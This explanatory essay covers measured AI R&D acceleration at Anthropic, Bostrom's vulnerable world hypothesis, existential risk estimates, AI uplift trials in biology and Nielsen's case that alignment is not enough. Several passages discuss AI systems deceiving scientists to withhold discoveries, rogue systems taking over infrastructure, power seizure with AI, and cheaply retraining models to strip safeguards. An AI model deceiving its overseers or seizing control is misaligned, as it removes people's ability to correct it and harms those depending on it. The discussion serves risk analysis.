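Anthropic's safety policy uses a more direct test, which is whether the pace of progress has doubled. As *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, a doubling means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. It does not mean doubling each researcher's output.

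METR (2026) found that Anthropic's early evidence, presented in its February 2026 risk report, did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

Later estimates ranged from about 1.5 to just under 2. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold, though METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, estimated a factor of at least 1.5. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

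On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the result of an 11-week investigation. Its researchers examined internal test scores, training data and computing budgets, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

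These findings appear to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. The August report covered an earlier period, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold by mid-July.

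A second apparent contradiction followed within days. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the card assessed a single model, whereas the filing was based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows a decision based on expectations, which makes sense when test results arrive long after the research that produced them. But the filing does not identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

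### How much weight the doubling can bear

METR's figure is the best available estimate of acceleration inside an AI company, but it is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

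In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's rapid gains in early 2026. The company had been behind on Epoch's index and may just have caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power in one round of training. METR's investigation weakens the second explanation more than the first, because its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

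METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot examine most of the reasons for this estimate. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

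Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick polls. Still, the figure is less implausible than it seems next to METR's result, a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from that result. AI progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that a year of faster research has already used up, she estimates that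 labour must speed up about tenfold.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether it compounds is uncertain. A single increase in pace could come from the early stages of a feedback loop or from a one-off gain due to good research assistants. Telling them apart would require several successive doublings, each taking less time than the last, and a single year of data with such wide margins cannot show that. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate.

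METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The measurements therefore make a software feedback loop more plausible than it was a year earlier, but they do not show that *r* is high enough for the loop to accelerate.

### From faster AI to faster technology

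A doubled pace at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI would speed up work on batteries, vaccines or weapons, because AI research is unusually easy for AI to accelerate. Much of the work is writing code, researchers can often score the results automatically, and the company that builds the tool is also its first user. Few other sciences have all these advantages.

Protein research shows how AI can speed up one step far more than the whole process. AlphaFold, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. But a predicted structure does not fully explain how a protein behaves. A drug company that starts from one must still make a compound and test it in people, so new medicines have not arrived 80 times sooner.

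Even finished inventions take time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building products on them, and people adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades in many areas, because organisations have to change how they work and people are rightly cautious where mistakes can kill. Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only decades after the technology became available, once owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work to suit it.

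This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change as fast as AI test scores. It is weaker against the century-in-a-decade estimate, which covers discoveries and inventions whether or not most people use them. A software feedback loop also doesn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting anything, since AI companies can use each new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

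Slow adoption gives institutions more time to deal with technologies that do harm only once millions of people use them, but it protects much less against a weapon that a single laboratory could build.

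## Does more technological power mean more existential risk?

Nobody knows whether a single laboratory could ever build a weapon that ends civilisation. The answer depends on what is physically possible, which people usually learn only by making the relevant discoveries. The premise that greater capability brings greater danger is therefore partly a claim about technologies that do not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

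### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or some shade of grey (harmful ones and mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he thinks technology policy has not been especially careful or wise. He argues that if the urn does contain a black ball, continued research will eventually draw it, and people cannot un-invent a technology.

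His precise claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his description of today's world order, and it has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
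2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction. He chose it because a disaster of that size would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures, such as the much stronger policing and global governance he discusses. A version of the hypothesis limited to existential catastrophe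 would be a stronger claim and need stronger evidence. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's first example is "easy nukes" (Type 1). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Most people would never have done it, but with so many people able to, hundreds probably would have.

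A more destructive technology can pose the same risk even if it is harder to use. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same year's work produced something able to kill billions, a single success could cause a global catastrophe.

In a "safe first strike" scenario (Type 2a), powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and incentives to use them, even if none of them wants to destroy the world. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, partly because they kept missiles on submarines, so striking first offered little protection. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack first.

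In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), many actors each have reasons to do a little damage, though none can do much alone. Bostrom imagines a planet several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, where ordinary driving and farming would cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

The last example is "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts ordinary matter into another form and destroys the planet. Even well-coordinated people would run the experiment, because they would have misjudged the danger. Physicists consider the chance of this accident negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, scientists had calculated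 that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

Wider access to dangerous technology matters most in the "easy nukes" example. In the other examples, the danger comes from rivalry, everyday incentives or error, so screening out a few murderous individuals would not remove it.

### Knowledge that can help or harm

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) explains why beneficial research might keep producing dangerous technologies. He argues that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Scientists who learn to control a biological system well enough to make a therapy safer can very often use the same control to cause harm.

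Nielsen's argument applies best to broad scientific understanding, which nobody can divide neatly into safe and unsafe parts before learning it. The argument does not imply that every discovery is equally dangerous, or that the harms always match the benefits.

Nielsen also thinks the right question is how vulnerable the world is, not whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false, because vulnerability changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not plausibly end humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using weapons that took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made smaller actors capable of world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

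Nielsen's earlier essay, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), proposed a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing and governance. He places a range of positions between the two.

His later essay also weakens the urn comparison. He argues that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them. A black ball could therefore exist without anyone ever drawing it, and institutions that steer research can affect whether anyone does.

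### How risk grows with access

A simple calculation shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Suppose that a technology could end civilisation, and that each actor who has it has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year. If *N* actors have it and each *p* is the same, the probability that at least one uses it that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Actors with access | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
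|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent |

The formula assumes that the actors' decisions are independent, but they could all depend on the same safeguard. Suppose a safeguard stops everyone in nine years out of ten and fails in the tenth, when each actor's chance is ten in a million. The average chance per actor is still one in a million, but with a million actors the average yearly risk is about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent. The decisions would also not be independent if actors copied each other. Bostrom expects that once one person had destroyed a city with an easily made nuclear weapon, others would be more likely to think of doing the same.

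The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. If the figure were one in a billion, a million actors would produce a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. The figure also combines two quantities, the chance that an actor tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. New technology can raise the number of actors and the chance of success, while better defences reduce that chance.

### What humanity's survival shows

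Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the risk of extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, is low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A less cautious test rejects any rate that gives a survival chance below one in ten, which puts the limit at 1 in 87,000. The same test gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 if survival is counted from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago.

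One objection is that only survivors can do the calculation. If intelligent life needs a long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long history behind them, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this bias and found it small in most cases. If the extinction rate were high, most of the few species that developed science would have done so early, and would look back on a short history. Their bound fails only if science requires a nearly fixed and very long period, which they consider implausible.

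The survival record covers only dangers our ancestors also faced. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, and applying the less cautious test to that period gives a very different result.

| Record | Highest yearly risk it allows, by the one-in-ten test |
|---|---|
| 2 million years of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 |
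| 81 years without another nuclear attack | about 1 in 35 |

Even if the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. Such a short record without an attack therefore cannot show that the danger is small.

Nuclear near misses add some evidence. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Nielsen credits each man with preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange, which is probably too strong. If Petrov had reported an attack, others would still have had to decide whether to launch, and one torpedo might not have led to general war. Bostrom notes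 that scholars disagree about how much luck the superpowers needed to get through the Cold War. The incidents do at least show that a great deal can depend on a few people under great pressure.

A nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the research in *Extinction of the human species*. They cite one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked sunlight. Another team of modellers predicts much less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats.

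### Estimates for the coming century

The best-known overall estimates come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed the estimates with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, including 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. Spread evenly over a century, a 1 in 6 chance is a hazard rate of about 0.18 per cent, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet.

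These numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. Ord based his estimate of natural risk largely on how long humanity has survived. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he pointed out that if the risk had been 1 per cent a century, people would have had very little chance of surviving 2,000 centuries. That chance works out to less than one in 500 million. He had no comparable record for human-made risks, so he gave his own judgement after studying the research. He put the risk from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000, so most of the total comes from technologies still under development, for which the evidence is weakest.

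*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that readers should not take his figures as completely objective or precise, since they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Even the order of magnitude is disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with a study that called extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because an existential catastrophe also includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

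Risk does not have to rise whenever technology improves. In his later lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling because of progress on emissions and better knowledge of how the climate responds. He thought nuclear risk had risen, but mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. By then, the world's nuclear arsenals had shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500.

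### Can AI make novices dangerous?

Part of the argument about access is that many more people could carry out dangerous laboratory work if AI can replace years of training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (February 2026) tested this directly in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled a dual-use procedure in virology. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

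Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

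Newer models might help novices more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Lack of practical skill was therefore probably not the only obstacle. The researchers did not test novices in a laboratory with the newer models.

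AI already makes a large difference to biology work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices with only the internet. The AI developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared its Beam model with another company's in a small planning exercise. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but a sample that small, with one extreme result, cannot support so firm a conclusion. The company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

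All these studies concern novices, so they provide little evidence about whether AI would help trained scientists, who can spot a model's errors and already have the practical skills the novices lacked.

### Whether defence can keep up

More wealth and knowledge also improve defence. Nielsen notes that as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, building codes and alarms. Poorer societies could not have afforded that. Some economists argue that faster growth could even lower total existential risk.

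AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra effort can favour attackers at first and defenders beyond some point. For example, if a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them, the attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders have not found and fixed.

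| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 1 |

If attackers and defenders both become more capable, a society could therefore become less safe for a while and safer later. The later improvement depends on whether defenders can find nearly every weakness and repair it quickly. A software company may manage that, but nobody can quickly update every human immune system or rebuild every city. Nuclear weapons are more than 80 years old, and governments still rely on deterrence and control of fissile material because they have no dependable defence against a large attack.

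Optimists often treat past success as a guide. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to analyse arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that the AI scientist Yann LeCun's case rests partly on the premise that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Across the interviews, optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Nielsen is less hopeful than LeCun because many defences require a coordinated response across society, which can move only as fast as its institutions.

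### Rare intent and unknown weapons

Very few people want to end civilisation, and fewer still are competent enough to try. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual counterexample. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. Its chemical attacks killed and injured many people, but far fewer than its leaders intended. The case shows that destructive intent can attract money and talent, but that these may not be enough to carry it out. Nielsen worries that advanced AI could supply the missing competence.

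Few people want to cause mass destruction, but this protects us less as more people gain the means to do it, since even a one-in-a-million chance per person adds up across a million people. It doesn't protect us at all against a safe first strike or worse global warming, which people could cause out of ordinary motives such as fear and convenience.

The more basic objection is that nobody knows of a cheap technology that could end civilisation. Nielsen accepts this, but replies that people have been bad at judging what nature allows before they understand it. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to President Truman, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never see a fire, and would have no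 reason to fear one until they learned enough chemistry to start a blaze that spread across the planet.

Such examples show that a hidden danger is possible, but not how likely one is on Earth. Nature has not produced a planet-wide disaster by accident, which is some evidence that there is no easy way to cause one. It is weaker evidence about deliberate design, because a scientist who understands a system can search directly for arrangements that would almost never arise by chance.

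Scientists can sometimes recognise that a technology is dangerous before anyone builds it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists, including some who had been pursuing related research, called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms that might evade the defences of humans, animals and plants. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own fears is that institutions will meet smaller problems first and learn from them, and he accepts that they have done so with thousands of innovations. For that to keep working, the early problems must be small enough to survive and must come long enough before the large ones. If a working safeguard takes five years to develop after a first accident, it will protect people from a far deadlier version that arrives in ten years, but not from one that arrives in two.

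## Would it be enough to make each AI system safe?

Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend and keep to the limits they set. If researchers solved alignment completely, no AI system would deceive its operators or try to seize power. But people would still decide what to ask AI systems to do, and a reckless government or a murderous cult could ask for something terrible.

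Nielsen argues from this that alignment cannot be the main goal of AI safety. He finds it plausible that AI systems could escape human control, but he thinks a huge increase in destructive power is dangerous whether people or machines hold it. His essays of 2025 and 2026 rest on four premises:

1. Powerful AI uncovers dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge.
2. Safeguards are easier to leave out or remove than capability is to build.
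3. Several companies, states and other groups will have powerful AI.
4. Alignment makes AI easier to sell, and so speeds up its development.

Aligning some AI systems is not enough if many groups can get dangerous knowledge from others that lack safeguards. The premise about sales supports the much stronger claim that alignment work can itself make the world more dangerous.

### Dangerous knowledge and removable safeguards

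Some gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. The virus needs to enter human cells and avoid the immune system, and someone trying to start a pandemic would want a virus with the same traits. Nielsen describes how the Arc Institute addressed this problem in Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. The developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data. The model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But Arc released the model and its training code openly, and its researchers acknowledged that further training might undo the safeguard. Companies that develop gene therapies have a commercial reason to do that training.

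In biology, then, useful knowledge is closely linked to dangerous knowledge. The link is strongest for whoever operates the AI, because a company can sell a finished therapy without giving customers the tool that designed it.

The best evidence that safeguards are cheap to remove is a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen adds that people have to agree on what an AI system should refuse to explain, because experiments can't settle that question the way they can settle how a virus works. He expects armed forces and many open-source developers to make different choices from companies selling consumer products.

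Esvelt's result applies most directly to open models, which anyone can download and alter. Customers of a closed model cannot retrain it freely, though someone might steal it, and users sometimes talk a model into ignoring its rules. A more helpful model does not guarantee a working weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from models without safety classifiers.

Removing a model's refusals leaves the rest of its alignment in place, so it still follows instructions accurately and doesn't deceive its user. A terrorist wants those qualities in an AI system too. Obedience makes a system more useful to whoever controls it, which supports Nielsen's view that control and safety are different.

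The more groups have powerful AI, the harder it is to rely on all of them. If 20 developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping their safeguards in place, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 36 per cent. A shared law or inspection system could improve the odds, but that would be governance, not alignment. Nielsen accepts that other groups might never build powerful AI if a single organisation gained totalitarian dominance, which would be a different kind of disaster.

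### Safety that customers pay for

Nielsen uses the term "market-supplied safety" for safety that companies provide because customers reward it. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this public failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better ways of controlling their models. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. A polite and helpful chatbot is safer in some ways and also a better product.

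Nielsen gives aviation as an example of the market working well. Passengers, airlines and manufacturers all suffer when a plane crashes, and deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told him that rear-facing seats would be very slightly safer still, but that airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as an illustration of how strongly the market demands safety in aviation. It also shows that markets supply only as much safety as customers want. Governments also helped make flying safe by certifying aircraft and investigating crashes.

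Markets do much worse when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on people other than the buyer, as with polluted rivers. Both problems could arise with AI. A customer who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday will notice if it is rude, but not if it would help a stranger design a virus.

Governments can make markets supply more safety by holding companies liable for harm to outsiders. Liability works poorly for catastrophes, though, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its own worth, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to order it to pay.

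### Fire and safer matches

Societies control fire mainly through fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, and hardly at all by making matches safer. Nielsen cites an estimate that fire cost the United States more than $300 billion in 2014, of which $273 billion went to such defences and the rest was losses.

He argues that making a powerful AI system safe is like trying to make a match safe, because the danger depends on what the flame can reach. He calls protecting everything outside the AI system "external alignment," and observes that this work has historically been slower and more expensive than work on the technology itself, and that the market has rewarded it less.

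The comparison supports adding protection outside AI systems, but it is a poor argument against making the systems safer. Child-resistant lighters prevent some fires even though matches are easy to buy. Unlike a match, an AI system can also warn its operator about an arsonist or refuse to help one.

The comparison is too reassuring in one respect, because people developed defences against fire over thousands of years, and each fire destroyed at most a city. Nielsen thinks it foolish to assume that governance will improve as quickly as AI does, though he agrees that better institutions have helped a great deal in the past. He imagines a sceptic objecting that anyone in 5000 BC would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet law, democracy and other institutions improved enough to prevent it.

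### What aligned systems could do for everyone else

Some of Nielsen's readers replied that a superintelligence could decline to develop dangerous technology. Its developers might train it to avoid anything that human institutions could not yet handle, and to warn people about what it foresaw. This is plausible, since scientists recognised the dangers of nuclear chain reactions and mirror bacteria before anyone had produced either, and a more capable system should be able to see further ahead.

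But this reply requires a different kind of alignment, because an AI system that does whatever its user intends would develop the weapon. A system that refuses must follow someone else's judgement about what is too dangerous. *Alignment is confinement*, a response to Nielsen, describes how a system trained to maximise human welfare might hide a discovery, or even deceive scientists to stop them making it themselves. People would then be like well-kept pets, and they would never have agreed on what counts as welfare. The system could instead refuse openly, but people would then know that there is something to find. Either way, a system that holds back protects the world only if other powerful systems do the same or it can stop them.

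Aligned systems could also help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. Alignment may matter more to defenders than to attackers, because a hospital or power company has to trust its AI every day, while an attacker can tolerate many failures if one attempt succeeds. Nielsen gives too little weight to this benefit. But defenders would still depend on institutions to act on better advice, for example by installing ventilation or vaccinating people.

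A responsible country or alliance that led in AI might protect everyone else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a strong lead could allow it to take stabilising measures during the fastest period of change. It might also keep its rivals from racing by promising them a share of the benefits. If AI creates enormous wealth, a guaranteed 80 per cent of it is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise would be very hard to make credible.

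Alignment is essential to this plan, because a leader with unreliable AI could not protect anyone. But the leader's intentions matter just as much. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a fully obedient automated army would remove that check. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected to Nielsen that if one AI system is going to dominate the world, everything depends on its alignment. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe. He also thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely while speeding progress towards one.

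Alignment is still necessary, because a rogue system might not need any new technology to do harm. If people let AI run power grids, supply chains and many ordinary robots, systems acting together could cut humans off from food and electricity. People have already been willing to hand over grave decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Nielsen regards a rogue superintelligence as one case of too much concentrated power. But safer buildings and better vaccines would offer little protection against an AI that already ran the infrastructure, so protection in this case would depend mostly on alignment.

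### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment is not the only problem worth preparing for. Some people who expect superintelligence think it is, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, but not those that arise early, can only be solved early, or take a long time to solve.

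| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs by hand | Mostly | Later AI would soon overtake the early work |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | The technology will probably arrive late |
| A seizure of power using AI | No | It could happen before superintelligence exists |
| Norms for autonomous weapons | No | States are setting precedents now |
| New treaties and institutions | No | Negotiation can take years, even with AI's help |

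The timing can be written as a simple condition. Let *H* be the year in which AI becomes able to help, *S* the number of years the solution then takes, and *P* the year in which the problem arrives. Waiting is safe only if

*H* + *S* ≤ *P*.

Suppose AI can help from year 5, a treaty takes three years with or without that help, and the problem arrives in year 6. Diplomats who wait for AI will finish in year 8, two years late. To finish on time, they must start in year 3, two years before the AI is ready.

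A seizure of power is perhaps the clearest case. A group could use capable but not yet superintelligent AI to take control of a country or an AI company. It would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use that system to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI systems could take over more easily with the help of people who already had some power.

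Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. If a country has a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, it might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee removes an 80 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. But the agreement has to hold even then, so it needs a means of enforcement that the winner cannot switch off.

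Early rules can last a long time. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and has hardly changed. That is a reason to act before others set bad precedents, but a mistaken early rule could last just as long, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

Even if a problem can wait for AI's help, people have to be willing and able to use it. Procurement and privacy rules might keep officials from using the best systems, and politicians might choose an AI adviser that flatters them, much as some now choose human advisers for their loyalty.

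This argument assumes less than Nielsen's. It holds even if no cheap weapon could ever end civilisation, as long as some important decisions arise before reliable AI help is available. Its weakness is that nobody knows *H* or *P*, so it gives much stronger support for starting some preparation early than for any particular choice of what to prepare.

### Obedient systems and the loss of human influence

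*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if nobody used a weapon or staged a coup, and every AI system followed its instructions.

They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the institutions can't work without them.

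AI could take away much of that influence while doing exactly what people ask. A company might replace its staff because its competitors have, a ministry might automate its offices to save money, and an army might buy drones that never refuse an order. Each system follows its instructions, but together they leave institutions with less reason to care what most people want. Kulveit and colleagues think those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will tend to lose out to those who don't.

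Fixing one institution may weaken another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. In the milder version of their scenario, people are rich but have little say. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

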